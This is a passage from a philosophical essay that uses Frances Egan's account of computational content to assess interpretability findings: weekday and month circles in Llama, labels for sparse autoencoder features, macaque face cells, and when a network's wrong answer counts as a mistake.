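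3. They compared sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 9 and 21 both mean September, but the swaps produced different numbers, so the model hadn't yet discarded the multiples of 12.

The strange answer 114 fits the other findings. Probes trained on plain addition picked out circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

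The model's errors also fit the two-step procedure. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was larger. A model that rotated around a circle of months would have no obvious reason to do worse on two months after December than on two months after June. Even when the model failed on questions like "twenty months after October", it had often computed the correct sum. In 63% of the swaps from such prompts, the addition problem produced the expected number, which is 30 for this example.

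The same neurons do much of this computation in every task. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 of them in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP layer, and removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Of the 28, 15 matter for weekdays and 16 for months. Each responds with one of the periods. One neuron with period 5, for instance, responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Together, the period-5 neurons produce a vector that points to the remainder of the sum, although this neuron by itself looks like one of the rules in a bag of heuristics.

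So the two accounts of arithmetic partly describe different levels of detail. For small sums in this one model, the evidence is better for an organized procedure, because activity from one task has predictable effects in another. Other results make it risky to generalize. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports an earlier finding that a set of attention connections carrying the numbers in plain sums fails on word problems and computer code. According to *Close enough?* (2026), other researchers found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read 347 as a single token.

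The findings about Llama also limit how freely we can rename its tokens. In a network trained only on one table of sums, nothing determined which number a token stood for. In Llama, August acts as 8 because it has the same effect on the sum as the numeral 8, so we could rename both together but not just one. The numbering of weekdays was less obvious, and Feucht and colleagues used other experiments to choose the numbering for their swaps.

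### The weekday theory in Egan's terms

Egan doesn't discuss language models in these terms, but we can sort what researchers know about the weekday questions into her categories:

- *Function.* If the days are numbered from Monday, the correct answer is the sum of the starting day and the number of days, modulo 7.
- *Algorithm.* The model adds as it would add ordinary numbers, using periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts the sum into a day.
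- *Structures.* These include the positions on the weekday circle, the pattern for the sum at layer 18 and the neurons that produce it.
- *Ecological component.* Weekdays follow one another in a fixed order and repeat every seven days, and people who write about them use their names accordingly. That is why a model that adds correctly will usually continue a text as a knowledgeable person would.
- *Gloss.* This point on the circle represents Tuesday.

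Here the function the network computes differs from the algorithm it uses, which couldn't happen in a network that computes sums by adding. The label "weekday" even suggests the wrong algorithm, a calculation with period 7.

The model's environment consists of text, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how text can produce such circles. They found that how often two months occur near each other in Wikipedia, compared with chance, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Suppose $C(d)$ measures this for months $d$ steps apart. The table of all pairs then repeats the same row, shifted by one place each time, and for such a table

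$$\sum_{j=1}^{12} C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12} = \lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12}.$$

Multiplying the table by a wave gives the same wave back, scaled by $\lambda_k$. A simple model that learns word vectors from such a table keeps the waves with the largest $\lambda_k$. Because neighbouring months occur together most, the wave that rises and falls once a year has the largest $\lambda_k$. Its cosine and sine place the months on a circle.

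The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues deleted every entry pairing two months from the table. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the seasons, and they were enough to put the months in order. The proofs apply to simple word-vector models, though the predicted shapes match those in language models well. The paper's statistics are for months, so the same explanation is plausible for weekdays but less well supported. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the account to other symmetries, including one among musical chords.

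None of this uses the claim that a point represents August. It does refer to seasons and what people write about them, but Egan puts such facts in the ecological component.

### Tuesday, or a time of the week?

Several labels would fit the weekday circle, and some lead to different predictions. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a weekday's position in Mistral slightly toward the day before, while "very late" moved it toward the day after. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously, so a point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday night.

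In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that suggestion, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the positions by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant words such as "very rainy" had effects of a similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the position halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute. A move of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

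The space between the days doesn't seem to represent uncertainty either. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" mostly moved the activity along the line from one of the two days toward the centre. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They say this may be specific to weekdays, since there are only seven names.

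Choosing a label is therefore less free than choosing between grams and ounces. The label "a time of the week" led to predictions that failed, and "Tuesday" did better. This still fits Egan's account, because she requires the content assigned to a state to match what the state varies with and how the system uses it. We can also describe the experiments without mentioning representation, by saying that researchers changed a position and the predicted hour hardly moved. But they checked the hour because of the label.

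### What is lost if the gloss goes?

Without the gloss, the theory still involves days, since its ecological component includes the calendar and the use of weekday names. It loses only the statement that an internal state *represents* a day. A researcher could still predict which answer the model will give and which swaps will change it, and explain why sums that go past the end of the week cause trouble.

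At layer 18, labels about days and months are a poor guide anyway, as these four questions show (with Monday as 1):

| Question | Sum at layer 18 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Six months after August | 8 + 6 = 14 | February |
| Six hours after 08:00 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 14:00 |
| Nine days after Friday | 5 + 9 = 14 | Sunday |

Egan had to imagine a second planet to give Visua's states a different content, but here the task changes inside a single network. The activations in the four cases must differ enough for later layers to produce the right kind of answer, but to the extent that the swaps work, the same pattern contributes to all four answers. The label "14" fits every case, whereas "represents February" would fit only one. A realist can reply that the pattern represents the number 14 throughout and that February appears only later. That is reasonable, but it means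 that the mathematical content explains what happens at layer 18.

Labels about days fit better at the start and end of the process, where the model reads "Friday" and prepares to write "Sunday". Beckmann and Queloz stress that language models learn to connect many different descriptions of the same thing. If "Tue", "mardi" and "the day after Monday" all led to the same point on the circle, the obvious way to describe what they share would be to mention Tuesday. Egan could also put this link to Tuesday in the ecological component, as a fact about what the model's state varies with. "Represents Tuesday" would then be a convenient summary of an open-ended list of descriptions that lead to that state.

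For now, the gloss also stands in for a missing explanation, which is one of the uses Egan allows it. Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how later layers turn 14 into February or Sunday, so the best available description of that step is that the model converts a number into a month or a day.

### Matthen's defence of cognitive content

The philosopher Mohan Matthen thinks cognitive content does more than this. In *Representationalism Defended*, a set of comments on Egan's 2013 paper, Matthen considers how people see a sphere. Suppose the visual system computes some mathematical content C when a person looks at one. Clever lighting can produce C without a sphere, and the visual system can't distinguish the two cases.

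People nevertheless respond to whatever produces C as they would to a sphere. They cup their hands to pick it up and expect it to roll if it is on a slope. Matthen says they have learned that spheres roll, not that things producing C roll, and they could tell the two apart by touch, for instance. So the expectation makes sense only if they took the thing to be a sphere. If children everywhere develop such responses without much experience of spheres, the content has a basis in the visual system and isn't a commentary added from outside. He therefore considers it artificial to separate out a "computational theory proper", as Egan does. Scientists may want to say that an organism computes C *and* tends to take C as a sign of a sphere, because it often is one.

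Matthen also supports this by pointing out that things look a certain way to us and that we often act on how they look. He then draws on the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between how a bird migrates and why migration evolved. Matthen suggests that, similarly, the mathematics explains how we identify spheres, while the usefulness of detecting them explains why we compute C.

Egan's *Explaining representation* (2013) replies to a published version of his comments. She agrees that theorists must study the environment to work out what a system computes, but she doesn't think this is a reason to include the environment in the description of the system itself. Why an organism has a certain system at all is a separate question, which a computational theory can't answer alone, and she doubts that answering it requires appealing to representation. For example, biologists can ask why some animals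 have compound eyes without saying that the eyes represent anything.

Egan suspects that her disagreement with Matthen is really about how things look in conscious experience. She thinks he wants that experience to govern the theory, whereas she takes scientific practice as given and asks how to understand it. A conscious experience may have content even if the unconscious states that produce it don't have their content essentially.

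Egan's reply doesn't discuss the sphere. Matthen's argument about responses is his strongest because it doesn't depend on experience. We can apply it to the weekday circle, though neither Egan nor Matthen does. When Engels and colleagues moved a position on the circle from Monday to Friday, the model tended to respond as if the prompt had said "Friday", whether the question was about two days later or three. On Matthen's view, that would be a reason to say the model takes the day to be Friday.

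But his argument works only if what produces the state differs from what the responses are suited to. People can check by touch whether something that looks like a sphere is one. In these experiments, the model's only information about the day was its name, so we can't tell from the answers whether the model responds to Friday or to the word "Friday".

Explaining why the model has these structures is likewise different from explaining why its answers are right. The statistics of text help to explain why months form a circle, but the circle isn't enough to answer the questions, since GPT-2 has it and can't answer them. To explain why Llama's answers are usually right, we also need its addition mechanism and the regularity of the calendar. Matthen could call the calendar's regularity the reason for the computation, and Egan already includes facts of this kind in her theory.

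In the same reply, Egan lists parallel distributed processing networks, early relatives of today's models, among systems with no structures that are "naturally interpretable as representations". That claim is hard to maintain for Llama, where a position on a circle varies with the weekday in the prompt and helps determine the answer. Her later work uses a looser criterion, by which the position counts as a representation once someone gives it a suitable gloss.

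A better test of Matthen's view would give a model a second way to determine the day, such as a date from which it has to work out the weekday. If the date and the day's name led to the same position, and the model used one to correct the other, it would be more natural to say that the model takes the day to be Friday. Egan could still add this second process to her list of causal facts, and Matthen would have to say what that list fails to explain.

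## Do word labels explain anything where no tidy function is known?

Researchers could work out how Llama answers "six months after August" because they knew which answers were right and had some idea of the arithmetic behind them. For most of what happens inside a language model, they know neither the right answers nor the computation that would produce them. They have long lists of features, each labeled with a few words such as "deception" or "violent content". Egan lets a gloss stand in for a theory that nobody has yet. Almost the whole theory is missing here, so if semantic labels ever explain anything by themselves, they should do so in this case.

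### How a feature gets its label

Single neurons are hard to label because many of them respond to unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap. Researchers try to separate and label them in four steps:

1. *Extract a direction.* They train a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network with which Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle. For each feature $i$, it takes a weighted sum of the model's activations $x$ and applies a threshold $\theta_i$:

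$$a_i = \begin{cases} w_i\cdot x + b_i & \text{if this exceeds } \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The autoencoder then approximates $x$ by adding up one direction for each active feature, scaled by $a_i$. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) examines autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer, of which only about 10 to 20 are active at a time.

2. *Collect examples.* They run the model on a large body of text and keep the passages in which the feature was most active.
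3. *Write a description.* A person could read the passages and name what they have in common. But autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and *DECODE* (2026) calls inspection by hand infeasible at that scale, so a language model usually writes the label. Some methods base it on the text that activates the feature and others on what the feature does to the model's output.
4. *Score the description.* They check whether someone who has only the label can predict how the feature behaves.

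One way to score a label is simulation. A language model is given the label and predicts the feature's activity at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. Suppose the label is "days of the week" and the text is "The shop closes on Tuesday afternoon". The model predicts 10 for "Tuesday" and 0 for the rest. If the real values are 9 for "Tuesday", 3 for "afternoon" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 0.94. If the feature is active only on "afternoon", the correlation is −0.20.

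In another test, called fuzzing, a model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Researchers can also test a label by steering, where they add the feature's direction to the activations of the model being studied and check whether its text changes as they would expect from the label.

### How well do the labels hold up?

OpenAI introduced simulation scores for single neurons in 2023. Doubts about them began the same year, when Huang and colleagues (2023) showed that a label can score well and still miss what a neuron causes, as Chen (2026) recounts in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*.

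Chen's own study shows that a score can be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the label. The website Neuronpedia stores fuzzing tests for features of GPT-2, a small and old language model. A typical test has twenty passages in which the feature is active and five in which it isn't. The active passages are 17 tokens long, and the software cut them out around the point of strongest activity, so that point is nearly always the ninth token. Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Over 500 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages, so guessing gets 0.5.)

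The stored tests don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. If the marks on the inactive passages were in random places, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. But a rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and that score doesn't depend on where the marks are.

The labels still carry information. Chen also scored 49 features on ordinary stretches of text, cut at random points to remove the clue. With the right labels, a commercial model's guesses had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity. With the labels shuffled among the features, it fell to 0.013. Even with the right labels, though, the correlation corresponds to only about 11% of the variance.

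Karne tested whether labels hold for text unlike the examples they were based on. Each feature in the test was active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and its label described a topic or meaning rather than a language or spelling, so the features should have done well. Karne then gave the model, Gemma-3-27B, the same sentences in Serbian, in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The features failed to activate on the Serbian versions up to four times as often as on English rewordings. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often on the Cyrillic versions as on the Latin ones, although the two contain the same words in the same order.

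The fourfold figure is an upper bound, because the English rewordings closely resemble the sentences Karne used to select the features. Karne also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, and a translation may end on a different word. Neither problem explains much of the difference between the two alphabets. The model does seem to have features that respond to meaning across languages, since the sets of features active on an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase overlapped about three times as much as those for unrelated sentences. But the labels did not indicate how far each feature generalized.

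Labels can also be too vague. *DECODE* mentions that two features might respond to arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between them. The label "mathematics" would be true of both but wouldn't distinguish them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs its judging model to be wary of labels such as "things" or "important words", and to give no credit for a label that describes only the topic of the whole sentence.

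A good score also doesn't show that the language model uses the feature. Chen notes that the usual measures give good scores even to autoencoders trained on untrained transformers with random weights. A feature can also be coherent before anyone finds words for it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses an intruder test, in which a judge who never sees a label tries to find the passage that doesn't belong with the others.

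### Two kinds of face cell

Even an accurate label might add nothing to a mathematical theory of the feature. Heemskerk argues, in reply to Egan, that a label can add something, and he takes his example from neuroscience. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao studied cells in the parts of the macaque brain that respond to faces. They marked landmarks by hand, such as the hairline and the corners of the eyes, on photographs of 200 faces. From these they derived 25 numbers that describe a face's shape. Another 25 describe its appearance, meaning the texture and colouring that remain after removing differences in shape.

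Each cell responds to a weighted sum of these 50 numbers. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes this as

$$r = \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c_0,$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of numbers for the face, $\mathbf{c}$ is the cell's own list of weights, which researchers call its axis, and $c_0$ is a constant. The sum $\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{f}$ is a dot product. Suppose there were only two numbers of each kind and a face had the values (2, −1, 3, 0), with shape first. A cell with weights (4, 1, 0, 0) would get 7, and a cell with weights (0, 0, 4, 1) would get 12. If the skin then changed so that the 3 became a 1, the shape cell would still get 7, but the appearance cell would drop to 4.

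Heemskerk argues that these two types of cell can't be distinguished mathematically, because both compute a dot product. Chang and Tsao write that the difference lies in what the cells encode, "not in the coding scheme". So they classify the cells partly by content, and Egan denies that computational theories do this.

Heemskerk's paper is inconsistent about where the two types are. In Chang and Tsao's data, most cells in the middle face areas prefer shape and most cells in the anterior medial area prefer appearance. Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing areas*, summarize this preference with an index that is 1 for a cell that responds only to shape and −1 for one that responds only to appearance. From the original study's plots, they estimate an average index of 0.29 in the middle area and −0.19 in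 the anterior one. A cell with an index of 0.29 still weights appearance more than half as heavily as shape, so the two types differ in degree.

Heemskerk also accepts a demand he finds in Egan, that a change of content must make a difference to the system. He imagines that all faces go flat, like mannequins' faces, and that each emits a sound wherever it used to have a particular shape. If the cells now respond to the sounds, and later areas can use them, the animal either stops recognizing faces or recognizes them by a different strategy. He says the system has changed in both cases.

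This example doesn't answer Egan's argument from duplicates, in which Visua and Twin Visua have the same machinery but differ in content. Cells that once responded to light and now respond to sound must have different inputs, so their machinery has changed along with their content. Heemskerk's better, simpler point is that a theory of face recognition has to distinguish the two kinds of cell and can't do it with the words "dot product".

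### The same argument about features

The argument carries over easily to language models, though Heemskerk doesn't apply it to them. In an autoencoder with 16,384 features, every feature computes the same kind of function, a weighted sum with a threshold. A theory that mentioned only the kind of function would describe the "deception" feature and the "violent content" feature in the same words.

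Egan can reply that they still compute different functions. Tripling a number and multiplying it by five are both multiplication by a constant, but they are different functions, and so are two weighted sums with different weights. Tsao describes the face cells this way too in The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*: "Each neuron is projecting a different axis."

Heemskerk anticipates this reply. He says that no mathematical principle determines a cell's weights, and that researchers find them by observing how the cell responds to shapes and textures. How researchers find the weights isn't a strong objection, because a provisional label can help someone discover a structure without becoming part of the theory. But the face cells' weights also can't be interpreted without a description of faces. If someone listed the appearance numbers before the shape numbers, each cell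 in the example would have the other's list of weights. To know that (4, 1, 0, 0) belongs to a shape cell, we have to know that the first two places stand for shape.

The reply is stronger for a feature in a language model. The feature's weights apply to the model's activations, which researchers can read directly without deciding what any of them stand for. The weights are also fixed, whereas a face cell's may change. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that single face cells have one axis for faces and another for other objects. According to The Transmitter, the cells first respond to general properties such as roundness, then switch to details specific to faces after about 100 milliseconds.

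So the weights distinguish one feature from another, but a researcher would learn very little from a list of several thousand weights about what the feature contributes to the model's answers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) proposes an account of features based on their weights, and researchers using such an account might one day find a pattern in them, as Nanda and colleagues did in the addition network. Without such a pattern, a feature's weights explain as little as the weight formula of a whole network.

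Egan's other reply is that the missing information belongs in the ecological component. The theory can include the fact that one feature tends to be active on passages about deception and another on passages about violence. Heemskerk objects that there are too many correlations for this to work. Faces usually appear with hands, for example, but hands play no part in face recognition. He thinks the system itself narrows the choice, because a state can carry only information that earlier parts can detect and later parts can recover.

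He illustrates this with "grue", a philosopher's invented colour that applies to green things seen before 2040 and to blue things seen after. An animal can't represent grue if it can't keep track of the date. It also can't represent grue if its later neurons respond the same way to the signals for green and blue, even if a scientist with electrodes could tell those signals apart.

These are good reasons to reject some labels, but Egan can add them to her theory because they are causal facts about what the parts detect and pass on. Heemskerk has shown that the theory must mention the shapes of faces as well as dot products, but not that it must also say the cells *represent* shapes, once it has said that their responses vary with these 25 numbers and that later areas use the result.

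His example doesn't fully meet his own standard either. He acknowledges that Chang and Tsao showed mainly what *researchers* can recover from the cells, and only hypothesized that the brain does the same. The labels may also change. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* found that cells in the anterior medial area respond mostly to local features and hardly at all to combinations of features. In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that it "cracked the code" for recognizing faces.

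A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers attach to the model, and the model never computes $a_i$ itself. As with GPT-2's weekday circle, researchers can extract a signal, but only interventions can show whether later layers use it.

Heemskerk also requires technical terms. In Chang and Tsao's study, "shape" means 25 numbers that anyone can calculate from a photograph, but "face" has no such definition, and Heemskerk concedes that calling the cells representations of faces is only a gloss. "Deception" and "violent content" are ordinary words too, so most labels in the feature directories are glosses even by the standards of Heemskerk, who defends content against Egan.

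### What a label can be short for

The question is difficult partly because researchers use the same few words to make different claims. A label can describe a feature's trigger (the text that activates it), its effect on the rest of the calculation, or its subject (what its activity is about). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, makes a related point about sentiment. A feature may predict a text's sentiment, let researchers steer the sentiment of the model's output, or be part of how the model itself identifies sentiment, and each claim needs its own test.

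Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer its customers, and a researcher labels one of the model's features "refund requests". (The example is invented.)

| Claim | What the researcher should expect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Active on "I want my money back" | Inactive |
| Trigger | Inactive on "The council will refund the toll" | Active |
| Effect | Increasing it makes the model discuss refunds | The model apologizes |

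All three expectations are wrong, so the label is false about both what triggers the feature and what the feature does. The researcher can relabel the feature as one that is active on the word "refund" and produces apologies when increased. The correction matters in practice because someone who switched off the feature to stop the model from granting refunds would make the model less polite without stopping the refunds.

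Now suppose two colleagues accept the corrected description but disagree about what the feature represents. One thinks it represents a complaint, and the other thinks it represents that an apology is due. They expect the same result from every test in the table, but they might expect different results elsewhere. The first may predict that "This kettle arrived broken" will activate the feature, and they can test that, but the result would be one more fact about the trigger. Once they agree, for every case they can think of, on what activates the feature and what it does, neither has any further predictions.

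A claim about a feature's subject is therefore useful mainly before the tests are finished. Nobody can test a feature on every possible text, and a guess about its subject helps researchers choose which untested texts to try. For example, if a feature is about violence, it should respond to violence in Serbian, which is the kind of prediction Karne's study tested. Such guesses were worth making even though the results were often disappointing.

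The same claim can also protect a label from evidence. If "violent content" describes the trigger, a feature that stays inactive on a violent sentence in Cyrillic is mislabeled. If it describes the subject, a defender can say that the label is right and the feature made a mistake. That defense may be only an excuse unless we can say what makes the inactivity a mistake, which is a separate question. Until someone answers it, researchers who audit a model would do better to treat labels as claims about triggers and effects, and to state which languages they tested.

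Natural language autoencoders put a model's activations into words, and researchers have used them to say why an advanced model behaved as it did. Training favours words from which the autoencoder can rebuild the activation, but those words may not state what caused the activation or what it caused. A description can therefore be good enough to identify an activation without explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection in its title.

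### What would make a label true?

Williams and colleagues are more hopeful about claims of subject. They think that explaining a network by its features is already a representational explanation, and that the contents make sense of the causal chain between the vehicles. They also think philosophers can help researchers choose their experiments. Researchers should study what activates a feature if its content depends on its relation to the input, or intervene on it and observe the behaviour if its content depends on its relation to the output. For example, Williams and colleagues ask whether language models represent causal facts about things in the world or only grammar and which words tend to occur together. Collecting the passages that most strongly activate a feature can't settle that question, because a passage about rain contains both rain-related facts and rain-related words.

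This is useful because it turns a vague question about meaning into several that someone can investigate. But the investigations Williams and colleagues suggest are again about triggers and effects. They also reject the idea that a network has one true set of parts. A larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. Williams and colleagues recommend judging each set by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding for a particular purpose. If they are right, the purpose helps decide which features there are to label, and a defender of labels has to accept more of Egan's pragmatism than Heemskerk does.

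Another approach is to look for content outside the network. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. The bank explains that 550 measures her creditworthiness. Lucie asks what makes it mean that, and the bank shows her the calculation. When she points to a neuron in the middle whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number means, the bank says it means nothing by itself.

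Cappelen and Dever think the bank is wrong to look inside SmartCredit for the meaning of its output. Externalist theories explain what people's words mean by causal connections with the environment, biological purposes and social relations, rather than by what is inside people's skulls. Cappelen and Dever want to apply these theories to AI systems, after removing the parts that apply only to human beings. One of their models is Saul Kripke's account of names, on which a name refers to a person because a chain of uses leads back to that person. Similarly, SmartCredit's output might mean "high risk" because of its causal history. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases in which a human assessor had scored someone's credit, and banks now use it to score credit. With other training data, the same program might have learned to judge people's political affiliation.

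This is a plausible account of the output. It explains how 550 can be a credit score even though nothing in the arithmetic is about credit, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the arithmetic. It also doesn't undermine Egan's main claim, because two networks with identical weights and different histories would calculate 550 in the same way.

History may not determine a single meaning either. Training rewarded SmartCredit for agreeing with the assessors. If the assessors were prejudiced against people who like French films, a network that copied the prejudice would have done better in training than one that judged the risk correctly. So it is unclear whether 550 means that Lucie is a bad risk or that an assessor would have thought so. The frog example raises the same problem. Cappelen and Dever propose to choose among theories of content by a principle of maximizing knowledge, centred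 on the interpreter. That gives the audience a part in the choice, much as Egan does, although they want a theory of what the system means rather than a gloss.

The neuron that produced 13,483 is harder for them, and so are the features in a language model. People used credit scores before SmartCredit existed, and its designers trained the network to fit that use. But nobody used the neuron's output for anything, and no assessor scored it. Training did shape the neuron according to what it contributed to the final score, so an externalist could appeal to that purpose. To say what the purpose was, someone would have to find out what the neuron responds to and what changes when its output changes. That answer would probably satisfy Lucie, who asked partly to learn what she would have to change to get the mortgage next time.

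## What makes a network's wrong answer a mistake?

Suppose a "violent content" feature stays inactive on a violent sentence in Cyrillic. To call this a mistake, we need a standard that the feature failed to meet. Such a standard is easier to look for in networks that add, because everyone agrees what the sums are. But it still isn't obvious why a wrong sum is a mistake by the network rather than a correct answer to some other problem.

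### Two ways to go wrong

Egan allows for two kinds of error. A mechanism can miscompute its mathematical function, as a pocket calculator might under water or a brain might after too much alcohol. In the reaching example, the vector from the hand to the cup is (15, 10). If the mechanism computes (18, 10) instead, the hand goes 3 centimetres too far. Egan notes that a spasm in the arm muscles could also make the hand overshoot, but that would be a different kind of malfunction.

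A mechanism can also compute its function correctly while the organism fails at its task. In low light, for example, a person may mistake a shadow for the edge of an object. Egan says the visual mechanism then misrepresents the shadow as an edge, although it computes the same function as always. Computing that function isn't enough to see what is there in poor light, so the mechanism misrepresents only relative to the task of seeing.

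Miscomputation also needs a standard. We can use a physical description of the wet calculator to work out which states follow which, and perhaps that water has damaged a circuit. But according to Egan, we can't say that the calculator got a sum wrong without the mapping to a function. If two states stand for 2 and 3 and the next state stands for 6, the calculator has made a mistake in addition.

Egan seems to place error differently in different papers. In 2014 she agreed with Chomsky that notions like error and mistake are not part of the theory proper. But in 2017 she wrote that function-theoretic descriptions, which are part of the theory proper, are normative, meaning they set a standard of correctness. The 2014 remark may concern only failures at a cognitive task, since she says in a footnote to the same paper that a malfunctioning device may misrepresent the output of its function.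 On that reading, the theory proper includes miscomputation but leaves misrepresentation to the gloss.

### A network that has only memorized

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained is a good test of this division at about epoch 1,400, though the application is not Egan's. By then the network had memorized its roughly 3,800 training pairs but still did badly on the other 8,900 or so. Suppose it has not been trained on the pair 68 and 57, and it answers 5. The correct answer is 12, the remainder when their sum, 125, is divided by 113.

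The network hasn't malfunctioned. Its weights determine an answer for every pair, and for this pair the answer is 5. The equivalent of dropping it in water would be a faulty memory chip that changes a number during the calculation. With bad weights, such a fault could even produce the right sum by luck:

| | Answer the weights determine | Actual answer | Judged by the weights | Judged by addition |
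|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 5 | 5 | correct | wrong |
| Run with a faulty chip | 5 | 12 | wrong | correct |

At this stage the network doesn't meet Egan's condition for being an adder, so it can't have miscomputed addition on the normal run. It computes a different function, which matches addition on the training pairs and differs from it almost everywhere else.

The wrong answer therefore looks more like the shadow case, in which a mechanism computes its usual function but fails at a task. The two cases differ in two ways, though. First, the pair 68 and 57 isn't abnormal in the way that bad light is. Second, Egan's theorist begins with a task that an organism clearly succeeds at. Someone who came across this network without knowing its purpose would find that it succeeds at reproducing a list of about 3,800 answers. She would have no obvious reason to think that its task was addition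 and that it was failing at it.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about people. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then asks how you know that this is what you have always meant by "plus", since you might have meant "quus". *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) gives the definition:

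$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. The sceptic accepts arithmetic, including that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about you makes you mean addition by "plus".

For the network, we can adapt the example by letting quus be the same as addition modulo 113 except for the single pair 68 and 57, where its value is 5. Suppose the training list includes the other two pairs in this table:

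| Pair | On the training list? | Addition modulo 113 | Quus | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30 | yes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100, 40 | yes | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 68, 57 | no | 12 | 5 | 5 |

The last answer is wrong by the standard of addition but right by the standard of quus. The training list doesn't determine which standard applies, because the two functions give the same answer for every pair it contains. Many other functions also fit the list. Each of the about 8,900 unseen pairs could have any of 113 answers, so the number of functions that fit has over 18,000 digits.

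The weights do distinguish between these functions, since they determine one answer for each pair. But if we count whatever answer they determine as correct, an undamaged network can never be wrong, so the weights can't give us a standard for identifying mistakes.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* uses Kripke's work to argue that if a finite record of use doesn't determine what a word means, a language model based only on such a record can't capture the meaning. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) suggests resolving Kripke's paradox by saying that the norms for using a word depend on what it means, not the other way round. This would explain why 12 is the right answer for a researcher who already means addition, but not why the same standard applies to the network, unless the network's symbols get their meaning from the researcher.

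### A history of success

Realists want a standard that doesn't depend on an interpreter, and Shea offers one in his 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*. He defines a task function as an outcome that meets two conditions:

- The system produces it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- A process in the system's past has stabilized it. Producing the outcome may have helped the system's ancestors to reproduce, helped the system itself to survive (if it is an organism), or led through learning to its present tendency to produce that outcome.

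For example, a child claps, her parent smiles, and she learns to clap when it is likely to make the parent smile. Making the parent smile is now a task function of her behaviour, regardless of any role evolution played. If she claps and her parent doesn't smile, her behaviour has failed by a standard that comes from her own history.

Shea also explains why the history is needed, using an example in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce two macaques. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right. At that moment, Shea says, there is no substantial sense in which one monkey gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Once the first has fed itself by reaching for grapes, it has a task function and can fail at it. The other has gained nothing by reaching to the right, so doing that does not count as a success.

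Neural networks have histories too. The philosopher Rosa Cao compares the objective in machine learning, which measures how well a network is doing, with fitness in evolution. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights a little at a time, then takes the place of selection. The analogy makes it natural to say that training gives a network a task, but it doesn't identify the task.

At epoch 1,400, the network can be described as giving sums or as giving the answers on its list. Both descriptions fit the 3,800 or so pairs in its training history, and training reinforced the same outputs under either one. If the network's task is to give sums, it fails when it answers 5 for 68 and 57. But that pair isn't on the list, so the network has no task for it if its task is only to give the listed answers.

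Weight decay later favoured the rotation circuit, and the network went on to grok. By Shea's own rule, this later success can't give the network the task of adding at epoch 1,400, even if training was already heading towards addition. He rejects forward-looking accounts of function because too many outcomes would prove useful in some possible future, and because a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does now.

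A network's wrong answer is a mistake most obviously because the researchers wanted the network to add. This explanation is fine for everyday purposes, and it is why Nanda and colleagues could speak of test accuracy, but it makes the standard depend on interpreters. Although Shea includes intentional design among the sources of task functions, he sets it aside in his theory of content because it depends on what the designer has in mind.

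### Training on false answers

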